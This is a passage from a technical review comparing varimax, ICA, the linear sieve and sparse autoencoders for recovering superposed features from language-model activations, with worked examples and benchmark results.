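Varimax would therefore choose the right sources in this example, and a theorem extends the result to the whole 2016 model. Fukasaku, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Algebraic Approach for Orthomax Rotations*, attribute the theorem to Bernaards and Jennrich. By this theorem, any rotation that leaves at most one nonzero loading in every row maximises varimax, and the solution is unique up to the order and signs of the factors as long as no factor is redundant.

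The ten-source experiment shows that the sieve can solve a problem that ICA cannot, but a solution already existed. Ver Steeg and colleagues included factor analysis but not varimax, a rotation method from 1958. They explained that factor analysis cannot pick out the correct model because many rotations fit equally well. That is true of factor analysis alone, but with accurate loadings, adding varimax would identify exactly the sources that the sieve found.

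The theorem does not establish how well varimax would have scored on those data, because factor analysis first has to estimate the loadings. Factor analysis did poorly in the single-source test, which suggests that this estimation can fail when there are many noisy variables. Varimax can also stop at a local optimum, as the sieve can.

Varimax is closely related to ICA. When the columns of loadings have length 1 and are perpendicular, the second term of V does not change under rotation, so varimax maximises a sum of fourth powers. The kurtosis version of ICA does the same with samples in place of variables. Varimax can succeed with Gaussian sources because the non-Gaussian pattern it uses is in the loadings. Spatial ICA of brain images has the same advantage.

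Varimax needs only moderate sparsity. Rohe and Zeng prove that any variable that is zero more than five sixths of the time, but not always, has heavier tails than a Gaussian. The loadings in the ten-source test pass this threshold, since 90 percent of them are zero. If the loadings behave like independent draws from heavy-tailed distributions, Rohe and Zeng's result also covers variables with several parents. Without such an assumption, overlap can cause errors. Fukasaku and colleagues show that a sparse solution need not maximise varimax when rows have more than one nonzero loading. The 2016 experiments never gave a variable two parents, so they don't show how well the sieve itself handles overlap.

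Varimax can also extract factors one at a time. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) describes a version that computes the rotation sequentially.

### The follow-up with Linear CorEx

A later comparison did include varimax, but with the joint method in place of the sieve. In *Fast structure learning with modular regularization*, Ver Steeg, Moyer and colleagues (2019) tested Linear CorEx on data with 64 hidden factors and only 300 samples. Each observed variable again had one parent, and its noise had ten times the variance of its signal (a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.1). The task was to group the variables by parent. The groupings were scored with the adjusted Rand index, which is 0 on average for a random grouping and 1 for a perfect one.

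The signal is hard to see in individual pairs of variables. Two copies of the same source have a correlation of 0.09, while the sampling error with 300 samples is about 0.06. With 576 variables, each variable shares its source with 8 others and is unrelated to the remaining 567. On average, about 4 of the 8 and 33 of the 567 would show a correlation above 0.09. A method therefore has to combine weak evidence from many variables, and Ver Steeg, Moyer and colleagues calculate that no method could recover the grouping with an error probability of 1 percent from fewer than 576 variables.

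Adding variables while keeping the number of factors fixed gives every factor more copies. Linear CorEx used these extra copies, and its grouping approached perfection as the number of variables grew. Ver Steeg, Moyer and colleagues call this effect a "blessing of dimensionality". The other methods, including factor analysis with varimax, ICA, sparse PCA and several clustering algorithms, improved slightly at best.

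Linear CorEx therefore has an advantage over varimax when samples are scarce. The ten-source test of 2016 had 10,000 samples, which reduces the sampling error of a correlation to about 0.01. The later result therefore does not show that varimax would have failed on that test. Neither paper compares the sieve with varimax.

The artificial data also match the method's assumptions. In the reviews of the paper published by NeurIPS (2019), one reviewer wrote that the data came from the same kind of model as the method, or a similar one, so its success was "not surprising". Another wrote that ICA should be equivalent to PCA on jointly Gaussian data and did not belong in the comparison. Both remarks apply equally to the artificial tests of 2016.

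Ver Steeg, Moyer and colleagues relaxed the assumptions in two further tests. In one, they correlated the hidden factors by mixing each with two others. In the other, they gave each variable an average of one extra parent. Linear CorEx still improved as the number of variables grew. This is the best evidence that methods in this family tolerate some overlap, though every variable shared more information with its main parent than with any other factor.

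The tests on real data instead involved estimating a covariance matrix from few samples. Linear CorEx gave the best result on 32 of 51 public data sets with more variables than samples. Ledoit–Wolf, a standard method that shrinks the covariance matrix towards a simpler one, was best on 18. The score was the likelihood of new data under a Gaussian model. One reviewer thought this might favour methods built on Gaussian assumptions, and Ver Steeg, Moyer and colleagues replied that most of the competing methods make the same assumptions.

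A good covariance estimate does not show that a Gaussian model's factors are the true sources, because rotating the factors leaves the covariance unchanged. Stock returns give more direct evidence about the factors. From 156 weekly returns of 1,491 American companies, Linear CorEx found factors that correspond closely to industries. The three stocks most closely tied to one factor were all homebuilders, and the top three for another were all electric utilities. Most companies belong mainly to one industry, so each variable in these data comes close to having a single parent.

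## What the linear sieve can see of superposed features

The linear sieve was tested on data with more variables than sources, where each variable had one main source. In superposition, there are more features than variables, and each variable mixes several features. The smallest useful example is again three features in a plane, with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reports that small networks trained on independent, equally important and equally sparse features tend to arrange them in regular shapes of this kind, including pentagons and tetrahedra, but warns that the pattern may partly be a peculiarity of the toy model.

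### Three features and two uncorrelated coordinates

Let the strengths s₁, s₂ and s₃ be independent, with the same distribution and variance σ². The activation has two coordinates:

x₁ = s₁ − ½s₂ − ½s₃,
x₂ = (√3/2)(s₂ − s₃).

Each coordinate has variance 1.5σ². The covariance between the coordinates is zero because the contributions of features 2 and 3 cancel, so the covariance matrix is 1.5σ² times the identity.

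The coordinates are still dependent. Suppose each feature is 1 with probability 0.05 and otherwise 0. If x₂ is zero, x₁ can be −1, 0 or 1. If x₂ is not zero, x₁ must be −½ or ½. So x₁ determines whether x₂ is zero, and the total correlation is 0.45 bits.

The linear sieve cannot find any of this. Write c for the variance of each coordinate and uᵢ for c wᵢ². The sieve's objective becomes

TC(X;Y) = ½ log [(1 + u₁ + u₂) / ((1 + u₁)(1 + u₂))].

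The denominator exceeds the numerator by u₁u₂, so the gain is negative unless one of the weights is zero. The best possible gain is therefore zero, from a factor that copies one coordinate or ignores both. The update rule leads there as well:

w₁ ← w₁/(1 + c w₂²), w₂ ← w₂/(1 + c w₁²).

Both weights shrink, the smaller one faster, until only the larger is left. The sieve then has a copy of one coordinate, which gives a gain of zero, and it stops. Ver Steeg and colleagues saw their slowest convergence on independent Gaussian variables, which also have no covariances to explain.

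The correlation measured from a finite sample is never exactly zero. With a million samples, it is typically about 0.001 in magnitude, which corresponds to 0.0000005 nats, and its sign is random.

The optional first step, which makes the distribution of each coordinate Gaussian, does not help here either. Exchanging s₂ and s₃ turns x₂ into −x₂ and leaves x₁ alone. The two features have the same distribution, so (x₁, x₂) and (x₁, −x₂) must have the same distribution too. Let g₁ and g₂ be the transformations. Since x₂ is symmetric about zero, g₂(−x₂) = −g₂(x₂), and therefore

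⟨g₁(x₁) g₂(x₂)⟩ = ⟨g₁(x₁) g₂(−x₂)⟩ = −⟨g₁(x₁) g₂(x₂)⟩.

A number equal to its own negative is zero, so the transformed coordinates are uncorrelated as well. This argument holds only when one of the axes lies along a feature. At most other angles, transforming skewed data can create a correlation. But that correlation would not reveal a feature's direction, because a correlation between only two variables leaves the sieve's weights undetermined, as it did for two copies of one source.

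### What the third cumulant adds

The features do leave traces beyond the covariance. Consider the projection of the data onto a direction at angle θ,

y = x₁ cos θ + x₂ sin θ = s₁ cos θ + s₂ cos(θ − 120°) + s₃ cos(θ − 240°).

Cumulants are convenient for studying such sums. The second cumulant is the variance, the third is the average cubed deviation from the mean, and the fourth is the excess kurtosis if the variance is 1. For independent variables, the cumulants of each order add up, and multiplying a variable by a number multiplies its kth cumulant by the kth power of that number. Adding the powers of the three cosines gives:

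| Cumulant | Value for the projection, as a multiple of the source's |
|---|---|
| Second | 3/2 |
| Third | (3/4) cos 3θ |
| Fourth | 9/8 |
| Fifth | (15/16) cos 3θ |
| Sixth | 15/16 + (3/32) cos 6θ |

The second and fourth cumulants are the same in every direction, as in the ten-source arrangement of Xiao and colleagues, so a search that maximises kurtosis cannot distinguish one direction from another. In the example with 0-or-1 features, each source has an excess kurtosis of 15, and every projection has an excess kurtosis of 7.5. The third cumulant, however, peaks at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, the directions of the features. If the features were unequal, the peaks would shift slightly from these directions, because each projection also contains contributions from the other two features.

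Third cumulants are useful only if the features are skewed. Bereska and colleagues use a toy model whose features are zero most of the time and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. If such a feature is present 5 percent of the time, its third cumulant is 5.6 after scaling to variance 1. If the features were instead symmetric about 0, their third and fifth cumulants would be zero, and the first cumulant to depend on the angle would be the sixth. For the source distribution that Xiao and colleagues study, it would be the eighth, because the sixth cumulant is also zero.

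ICA can use these higher-order statistics, but it returns two perpendicular components. The lines through the three features are 60 degrees apart, so at most one feature can match a component. If the first component is x₁, which lies along feature 1 and has a correlation of 0.82 with it, the second must be x₂, the scaled difference of the other two features. Its correlations with them are 0.71 and −0.71.

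The difference, x₂, is less Gaussian than the feature, x₁, on FastICA's usual measure, the average of log cosh. When both are scaled to variance 1, the average is 0.243 for x₂ and 0.259 for x₁, compared with 0.375 for a Gaussian. x₂ contains only two of the three strengths, while a projection along a feature contains all three. If the search settles on x₂ first, the second component has to be x₁, so ICA still recovers one of the three features, and the random start determines which one.

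### Different features with the same covariance

The three-feature example is a case of a general limit. If D is the diagonal matrix of the features' variances, the covariance of x = As is

C = ADAᵀ.

The linear sieve uses only the covariance matrix of the data, ADAᵀ, so any two sets of features with the same ADAᵀ give the same result. For example, three features with variance 1, spaced at 120 degrees, have the covariance matrix 1.5I. So do two perpendicular features with variance 1.5, however the pair is rotated, and five features with variance 0.6, spaced at 72 degrees. A round Gaussian cloud with variance 1.5 in every direction also has this matrix.

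By symmetry, the same result holds for the other regular shapes in *Toy Models of Superposition*. For example, four equal features that point to the corners of a tetrahedron have a covariance matrix proportional to the identity in three dimensions. The linear sieve therefore cannot detect features arranged in these shapes.

Less regular arrangements can leave some covariance. If feature 2 has twice the variance of the other two, x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of −0.22, and the sieve can explain 0.024 nats. If feature 1 has the larger variance instead, the correlation stays at zero because that feature lies along an axis.

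In high dimensions, the covariance matrix C can contain far fewer numbers than the feature directions do. For example, it has 295,296 distinct entries for 768 coordinates, while the directions of 7,680 features contain 5.9 million numbers. *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP* assumes that the matrices aⱼaⱼᵀ, one for each feature direction aⱼ, are linearly independent, which allows at most 295,296 features in this case. Under that assumption, every feature's variance can be calculated from C if the directions are already known. However, C alone doesn't determine the directions, because infinitely many sets of directions are consistent with it.

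Assuming that each source affects only a few variables can reduce the number of possible answers. Abrahamsen and Rigollet's algorithm requires this assumption to recover more sources than variables from a covariance matrix. In the example of three features in the plane, two features affect both coordinates and the third affects one, so there is almost no sparsity to use.

Even with informative covariances, the deterministic linear sieve could return at most 768 factors for GPT-2 Small, one for each dimension.

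### Turning the axes

One pair from the earlier four-variable example shows how strongly the linear sieve depends on the choice of axes. Its covariance matrix is

C = [[2, 1], [1, 2]].

On the original axes, the sieve finds a factor that explains 0.144 nats. If the axes turn by an angle ψ, the dependence available to the sieve becomes

½ log [(4 − sin² 2ψ)/3].

A rotation of 22.5 degrees reduces the total correlation to 0.077 nats. A rotation of 45 degrees reduces it to zero, because the new variables have variances of 3 and 1 and no covariance. The rotation leaves the distances between the points unchanged.

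This happens in any number of dimensions, because PCA always finds axes along which the data are uncorrelated, and a linear sieve has no correlations to explain in those coordinates. Reducing activations with PCA first, as many ICA programs do, would therefore disable the sieve.

Rotating the recording axes can also create dependence. Two independent signals with variances 3 and 1 give uncorrelated recordings when each has its own axis. If the axes are at 45 degrees to the signals, the covariance matrix is again [[2, 1], [1, 2]], and the sieve finds a common factor although the signals have no common source. It cannot distinguish this case from two noisy copies of one source with the same covariance matrix.

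ICA does not have this problem. Rotating the data by Q also rotates the whitened data, from v to Qv. The least Gaussian directions rotate with them, so the components along those directions are unchanged. The search may still reach a different local optimum from a different start, but the criterion for a good solution does not depend on the axes. The linear sieve, by contrast, needs meaningful coordinates, and whether a residual stream has them is an empirical question about trained networks.

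### Factors that are not linear

These limits apply to the linear, Gaussian version of the sieve. Ver Steeg and Galstyan's original decomposition allows a factor to be any function of the variables. Ver Steeg and colleagues expected a nonlinear version for continuous data to be straightforward but left it to future work.

Adding x₂² as an extra variable would let a linear sieve detect the dependence in the three-feature example, because the correlation between x₁ and x₂² is −0.55. Covariances that involve squares are third and fourth moments of the original data, so adding squares gives the sieve some of the information that ICA uses. It also raises the limit on the number of factors. The drawback is the number of extra variables, since 768 coordinates have 295,296 squares and pairwise products.

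An unrestricted nonlinear factor can do better. For the 0-or-1 features, the sieve's objective gives these scores to three possible binary factors:

| What the factor indicates | Dependence explained |
|---|---|
| Exactly one of features 2 and 3 is present | 0.45 bits |
| Feature 2 is present without feature 3 | 0.18 bits |
| Feature 1 is present | almost 0 |

The first factor explains all the dependence, so the sieve would choose it and stop. It would have detected what the linear version missed, but its only factor would not be a feature. Feature 1 scores almost nothing because x₂ does not contain it, so knowing whether it is present does not help explain the dependence between the coordinates.

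The result of a nonlinear sieve also depends on the axes. Rotating them by 10 degrees gives each of the seven possible activations its own value on each coordinate, so either coordinate determines the other. The total correlation rises from 0.45 to 0.86 bits, and every binary factor now explains an amount equal to its own entropy. The best factor indicates whether the activation is zero and explains 0.59 bits, compared with 0.29 for a factor that indicates whether one particular feature is active.

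Two binary factors can distinguish only four cases, so a sieve needs at least three to explain all the dependence among seven points. A nonlinear sieve can therefore return more factors than there are dimensions. The later factors might come close to features, because 95 percent of nonzero activations contain exactly one feature. The first factor would still be a general sign of activity.

### Estimating the dependence and removing it

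A nonlinear sieve for activations would need a way to estimate its objective, since covariances no longer suffice. Gao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2018), in *Auto-Encoding Total Correlation Explanation*, provide one for the related CorEx objective. If the factors Y₁, …, Yₘ are independent once x is known, that objective equals

Σᵢ I(Xᵢ;Y) − Σⱼ I(Yⱼ;X).

Both sums are hard to calculate, but neural networks can bound them. One network predicts each variable from the factors, and the quality of its predictions gives a lower bound on the first sum. The second sum has an upper bound that measures how far each factor's distribution, given the data, lies from a fixed reference distribution. Together, the two bounds give a lower bound on the whole objective, and training can raise this lower bound.

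With a Gaussian reference distribution, the result has the same form as the objective of a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into noisy codes and reconstructs it from them. The user can choose any number of factors, but Gao and colleagues fit them jointly, so their method has no remainders and is not a sieve.

Other work addresses related estimation problems. *Deep Deterministic Nonlinear ICA via Total Correlation Minimization with Matrix-Based Entropy Functional* estimates the total correlation of a network's outputs so that training can reduce it. *Efficient Solvers for Wyner Common Information with Application to Multi-Modal Clustering* (2024) develops algorithms for Wyner's problem and proposes using them to find what several types of data have in common.

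Kerby and colleagues use a simpler method, grouping nearby data points and fitting linear factors within each group. In the plane, if feature strengths vary, activations that contain only feature 2 lie along one line, so their coordinates are perfectly correlated within that group even though they are uncorrelated overall. The method would be less useful when dozens of features are present at once, because there are so many possible combinations.

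Noise-free data also cause the same difficulty for a nonlinear sieve as for the linear one. When a single feature is present and its strength varies continuously, one coordinate usually determines the other exactly, so the total correlation is infinite. A nonlinear sieve would have to add noise too, and the amount added could affect which factors it chooses.

The remainder is less of an obstacle than it was for the discrete sieve. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, describe a construction that the mathematician Georges Darmois published in 1952. Applied to the sieve, it replaces each value with its percentile among samples that have the same value of the factor:

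X̄ᵢ = F(Xᵢ | Y),

where F is the conditional cumulative distribution function. Percentiles are uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the value of Y, so the remainder is independent of the factor. For continuous variables, the percentile and Y together also determine Xᵢ. Both of the sieve's conditions hold, and each variable stays a single number.

For a binary factor, the calculation only requires sorting the samples into two groups. A continuous factor is harder because the sieve must estimate how the whole distribution of each variable changes with Y. In the Gaussian case, the percentile contains the same information as the linear sieve's remainder.

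### Choosing among independent descriptions

Darmois's construction also shows why independence cannot identify the features. It keeps x₁ and replaces x₂ with its percentile given x₁. The resulting two variables are independent and together describe the data completely, but neither has to be a feature. The construction could have started from any other function of x₁ and x₂. The extension to many variables, described in *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019), makes each new variable independent of all the earlier ones, and its result is also far from unique.

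The sieve first extracts the factor that explains the most dependence, which favors some of these descriptions over others. In the three-feature example, this rule selects the wrong factor. Karakasis and Saad warn of a related problem with methods that look for agreement between two sets of measurements. If the methods can choose from a rich class of transformations, the transformations themselves can create the agreement.

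Hyvärinen and colleagues review assumptions that make nonlinear ICA identifiable. One is that the sources change over time in a structured way, and another is that their distributions vary with something observable, such as the experimental subject. A third restricts the mixing, for example by limiting how many variables each source affects. Zheng and colleagues use sparse connections of this kind and can identify even Gaussian sources up to order and scale. Text has a natural order and comes from different documents, so the first two assumptions may have counterparts in activations. But the basic model behind these results requires the mixing function to be invertible, which it is not in superposition.

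If the linear representation hypothesis is right, the mixing itself offers a better criterion, because features enter the activation linearly and only reading them back requires a nonlinear function. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map can recover every combination of k active features only if the activation's width grows almost as k². With sparse optimisation, the width can grow in proportion to k, apart from a logarithmic factor.

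A sieve could divide the work the same way, computing each factor with a nonlinear function but removing it by subtracting a fixed direction multiplied by the factor's value. This would rule out the factor selected in the three-feature example, which is whether exactly one of features 2 and 3 is present. The average of x₂ is zero whether or not this is the case, so there is nothing to subtract, and x₂ still contains information about the factor. Subtracting a correctly decoded feature, by contrast, leaves only the other features, which are independent of it.

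Neither Ver Steeg's group nor the later work on estimation combines a nonlinear factor with this kind of remainder. Sparse autoencoders come closest in form. They extract features with a nonlinear encoder and add them back as fixed directions, but they learn all the directions together and do not measure total correlation.

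## What ICA and sparse dictionaries recover from language models

Standard ICA returns no more components than a language model's activations have dimensions, and its proofs assume independent sources. It could still find useful directions in a real model, though it looked like a weak baseline in an early comparison in 2023.

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia-70M, a small language model with a 512-dimensional residual stream. They compared the SAEs' directions with ICA components, principal components, random directions and the original axes. They scored each direction by having GPT-4 describe the text on which it was most active, then having GPT-3.5 predict its activity on other text from that description. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual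 activity. The SAE's advantage was largest in the early layers. ICA was the best of the alternatives and matched the SAE in layer 4. In the final layer, the SAE was barely ahead.

In this comparison, Cunningham and colleagues gave ICA about 4 million activations because it converged slowly, while their SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million. Liu and Han later pointed out that the baseline also used an unoptimised version of FastICA from scikit-learn, a general-purpose software library. The result is therefore better evidence about that program on that amount of data than about ICA in general.

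Cunningham and colleagues suggested that ICA did comparatively well because interpretable directions tend to have heavy tails. But they found only a weak correlation between a direction's kurtosis and its score, reported as 0.24 in the text and 0.15 in a table.

### Getting ICA to converge

In 2026, Liu and Han returned to the question using a million activations from each layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. FastICA normally stops when every component has settled on a direction, so with hundreds of components, a few that keep oscillating can prevent it from converging for a whole layer.

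Some tokens have unusually large activations, which can dominate the statistics, so Liu and Han divided every activation by its length before whitening. They also accepted a layer if 95 percent of its components had settled. If a layer still failed, they halved the number of components and tried again. Of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, the number that passed with a million activations was:

| Activations | All components must settle | 95 percent is enough |
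|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 2 | 6 |
| Divided by their length | 8 | 10 |

The rise from 2 layers to 10 comes partly from a better search and partly from a more lenient test. A layer with 768 components can pass that test even if 38 of them are still changing, though Liu and Han flag these as unstable.

Dividing by the length does not change the feature directions. If x = As, then

x/‖x‖ = A(s/‖x‖),

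with the same matrix A. But all the strengths at a token are now divided by the same number, so one strong feature reduces the others. This adds a dependence between sources that ICA assumes is absent.

Convergence is also poor evidence that the components are real. With only 1,000 normalised activations, 9 of the 12 layers passed the strict convergence test, one more than with a million. In 768 dimensions, 1,000 points are so few that almost every point has a direction that separates it from the rest. Such a direction is extremely non-Gaussian, so FastICA can converge to it even though it reflects a single token.

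With the full million activations, excess kurtosis was highest for the ICA components, lower for SAE directions and lowest for random directions. The ICA result is unsurprising because ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions. The SAE result is more informative because the SAEs were not trained to maximise kurtosis, so it supports the idea that directions tied to features tend to be non-Gaussian.

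### Labelling the components

Liu and Han drew 50 settled components at random from each model to find out what they respond to. Annotators examined the text on which each component was strongest, proposed a label, and tested it with new prompts. They gave 127 of the 150 components a high-confidence label, 8 a medium-confidence one and 7 a low-confidence one. The other 8 had no clear interpretation.

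Many labels are simple. The annotators found that 54 components respond mainly to particular words, such as "after" or "very". Others depend on more context, such as a component for cryptography and computer security and another for references back to one of two recent alternatives. A component in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, labelled "financial", seems to follow the topic rather than a single word. It is active at "bank" and stays active at "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash" later in the same sentence.

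These labels can be tested using the prompts. In a sentence about going out to play after finishing homework, the "after" component scores −22.4 at the word "after" (the minus sign is arbitrary). Replacing that word with "when" changes the score to −1.0.

A second expert wrote new prompts to test all 127 high-confidence labels and judged 121 labels supported and 6 partly supported. This expert knew the original labels, so the check was not blind. The study also has no comparison group of SAE features or random directions labelled in the same way, so it is hard to say how good 127 out of 150 is.

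Liu and Han call the labels working hypotheses. An annotator who starts from a component's strongest examples may miss weaker features mixed into it, and the network may not use a direction even if it can be labelled. Still, the labels show that ICA can find recognisable patterns in a language model, which the 2023 baseline had left in doubt.

Liu and Han also measured how much context each component needs. They shortened the text before a token to find the fewest tokens that kept the component among the 15 strongest, with the same sign. Components with higher kurtosis usually needed less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. Six of the eight components without a clear interpretation had an excess kurtosis between −1.1 and 1.2. ICA has little information for identifying such nearly Gaussian directions, so the sieve might be useful there.

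### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE, unlike standard ICA, can learn a dictionary with many more directions than dimensions. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, the network computes

c = ReLU(Mx + b),
x̂ = Mᵀc.

Each row of M is a direction of length 1, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The coefficients c are the estimated feature strengths, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Training adjusts M and b to minimise

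‖x − x̂‖² + α Σⱼ cⱼ.

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation. The second penalises large coefficients and pushes most of them to zero. The directions need a fixed length, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the coefficients.

The penalty leads the SAE towards the features. In the earlier example of three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, a dictionary made of the two axes and their opposites can rebuild every activation exactly, so the error term alone does not favor the features. But if only feature 2 is present, with strength 1, the activation is (−0.5, 0.87). Rebuilding it from the axes takes coefficients that add up to 1.37, while a dictionary of the three feature directions needs a single coefficient of 1.

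This saving depends on the features being rare. If features 1 and 2 are both present with strength 1, the readouts along the three directions are ½, ½ and −1. After ReLU, the coefficients are ½, ½ and 0, so the SAE rebuilds only half of the activation. If each feature is present with a small probability p, the probability that two occur together is proportional to p², while the saving in coefficients is proportional to p. For a fixed α, the feature directions therefore do better than the axes once p is small enough.

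The penalty also makes estimates too low. For a single feature with strength t, the coefficient that minimises the loss is t − α/2. Later designs control sparsity in other ways. TopK SAEs keep only the k largest coefficients for each activation, and BatchTopK SAEs apply the limit to a whole batch, so some activations can use more coefficients than others. JumpReLU SAEs set coefficients below a learned threshold to zero. Matryoshka SAEs also require the first part of the dictionary to rebuild the activation alone, which encourages general features to come first.

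Unlike ICA with a full set of components, an SAE loses information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced the activations in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with the SAE's reconstructions, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

A lower error does not guarantee better features, however. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) tested SAEs on 1,112 pairs of contexts that share a word. The word had the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half, such as "space" for the universe and for a gap between teeth. The paper checked whether the SAE's most active feature changed when the meaning did. Plain ReLU SAEs had the highest F1 score, which combines precision and recall, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK, although researchers had designed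 the last two to improve the trade-off between error and sparsity.

### Matching pursuit

An ordinary SAE reads all its coefficients from the same activation in one pass, so overlapping features distort each other's readouts. Matching pursuit, an older signal-processing algorithm, finds one feature at a time. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, used it as the encoder of an SAE. For a given activation x, the steps are:

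1. Set the residual r equal to x.
2. Find the dictionary direction d with the largest readout d·r.
3. Add d·r to the coefficient of that direction, and subtract (d·r)d from r.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

In the example with features 1 and 2 both present, both readouts start at ½. If the algorithm picks feature 1 and subtracts it, the readout for feature 2 rises to 0.75, because the overlap with feature 1 now reduces it less. After three more steps, the coefficients are 0.875 and 0.94, and they approach the correct value of 1 with further steps. The one-pass SAE gives ½ for both.

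Like matching pursuit, the sieve subtracts what it has found and searches again, but it does so for the whole data set at once. Each layer removes the same factor from every activation, leaving remainders that are uncorrelated with that factor across the data. Matching pursuit works on one activation at a time, using a dictionary learned beforehand, and may subtract different directions from different activations. After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the direction just subtracted.

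Matching pursuit can use a dictionary larger than the number of dimensions because it removes each chosen direction only from the current residual. The deterministic linear sieve removes a dimension from the entire data set with every layer, so it runs out of dimensions after 768 layers on GPT-2 Small. Matching pursuit can also choose the same direction again later, since subtracting an overlapping direction may bring some of it back. Orthogonal matching pursuit prevents this by keeping the residual perpendicular to all earlier choices. Costa and colleagues found that the residual often stays nearly perpendicular to earlier choices in ordinary matching pursuit too.

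The matching-pursuit SAE is designed for hierarchical features, such as an animal and its species. In the artificial data used to test it, features at different levels were perpendicular, while features at the same level could overlap. It was the only type of SAE tested that preserved both patterns.

### Planting the true features

Tests on artificial data can check the answer directly. Researchers choose the feature directions and strengths, combine them as x = As, and give the SAE only x. To score the result, they pair each learned direction with a different true one, choosing the pairs that are most similar overall. The score is the average absolute cosine,

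MCC = (1/K) Σⱼ |wⱼ·dⱼ|,

where wⱼ and dⱼ are the learned and true directions in pair j, both of length 1, and K is the number of pairs. MCC stands for mean correlation coefficient. As Shi and colleagues stress, finding the directions and recovering the strengths are separate tests. A method can learn a direction correctly and still report the feature on the wrong tokens, so researchers often also compute an F1 score for whether each feature is present.

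*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a large test of this kind, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 present at once. The features' base probabilities range from 0.05 percent to 40 percent. Two thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a feature can be present only if its parent is, and features with the same parent are never present together. These features violate ICA's independence assumption, much as real features of text probably do.

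Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE, each with 4,096 directions, on 200 million samples. Matryoshka SAEs detected features best, with an F1 of about 0.88. Logistic regression trained on labels averaged an F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. A linear readout with a threshold can therefore detect these features almost perfectly, even though superposition prevents it from recovering their exact strengths. The SAEs, which were trained without labels, did not learn readouts this accurate.

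*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports MCC scores between 0.56 and 0.79 for 35 SAEs trained on the same benchmark. Random directions would score about 0.15, so the SAEs learned a good deal. But MCC is an average, so it doesn't show how the errors are spread. A score of 0.79 could mean that every learned direction is 38 degrees from its true one, or that three quarters are exact and the rest are no better than chance.

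The SAEs in this test also have only a quarter as many directions as features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this ratio because they assume that real models have more features than any SAE has directions. With too few directions, an SAE can reduce its error by mixing several features into one direction. A low score therefore does not show that an SAE with enough directions would fail.

Matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations best but did poorly on MCC and F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs explained even more of the variance but recovered the features less well. When many directions overlap, the algorithm can fit an activation closely using the wrong ones. The same pattern appeared with a deeper hierarchy, even though matching-pursuit SAEs were designed for hierarchical features. The success that Costa and colleagues reported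 may therefore not extend to activations with heavy superposition.

### When recovery succeeds

Reported recovery is almost complete in some smaller tests and almost zero in others. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) planted 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and gave the SAEs the correct dictionary size and number of active features (20). BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67 to 73 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) reports that a modified training algorithm recovered nearly all of 4,096 features in 128 dimensions.

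Both tests have 32 features for every dimension. An important difference is how many features are present at once, since the successful test combined only three. Suppose that an encoder already knows all the true directions and that every active feature has a strength of 1. The readout for an absent feature is then random interference, with a standard deviation of about √(k/n) for k active features in n dimensions. This gives:

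| Test | Active features | Dimensions | Typical interference | Absent features with a readout above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | 20 | 100 | 0.45 | about 40 |
| *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* | 3 | 128 | 0.15 | almost none |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 34 | 768 | 0.21 | almost none |

In the first test, a single linear pass would find about twice as many false features as there are real ones, even with a perfect dictionary. In the other two tests, the features stand out clearly from the interference. These results are consistent with the success of logistic regression on SynthSAEBench and with *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which finds that SAEs generally fail to recover all the features unless the features are extremely sparse.

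The number of active features cannot be the whole explanation, because the training methods also differed. Korznikov and colleagues found that a TopK SAE recovered nearly all the directions in their "constant" setting, even with many features active at once. A method can learn a direction from many samples even when the direction's strength is hard to estimate from any one of them.

Better decoding can help once the directions are known. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses artificial activations with 3,072 features in 768 dimensions, about 60 of them present at a time. With the dictionary fixed, searching for the best coefficients separately for each activation gave more accurate feature strengths than the SAE's encoder.

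High scores can be misleading if the true directions resemble each other. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) warns that one learned direction may then be similar to several features. In one of its tests, each feature direction combines a random part with a part that all features share, with squared weights of 0.3 and 0.7. A dictionary that learned only the shared part would have a cosine of about √0.7 ≈ 0.84 with every feature, without separating any of them.

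No published benchmark with planted features appears to compare ICA with SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested only SAEs, but their data would also be suitable for testing ICA. ICA could return at most 768 directions, but this limit would not by itself lower the MCC, which counts only matched pairs. The score would be lowered by the requirement that components be perpendicular after whitening. If the activations vary equally in every direction, the best perpendicular match to 768 random feature directions has an average cosine of about 0.85. That is higher than the SAEs' scores, so a good result for ICA is geometrically possible. It is unknown whether FastICA would come close to 0.85, and at least 15,616 features would still have no component of their own.

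### Comparing ICA with sparse autoencoders

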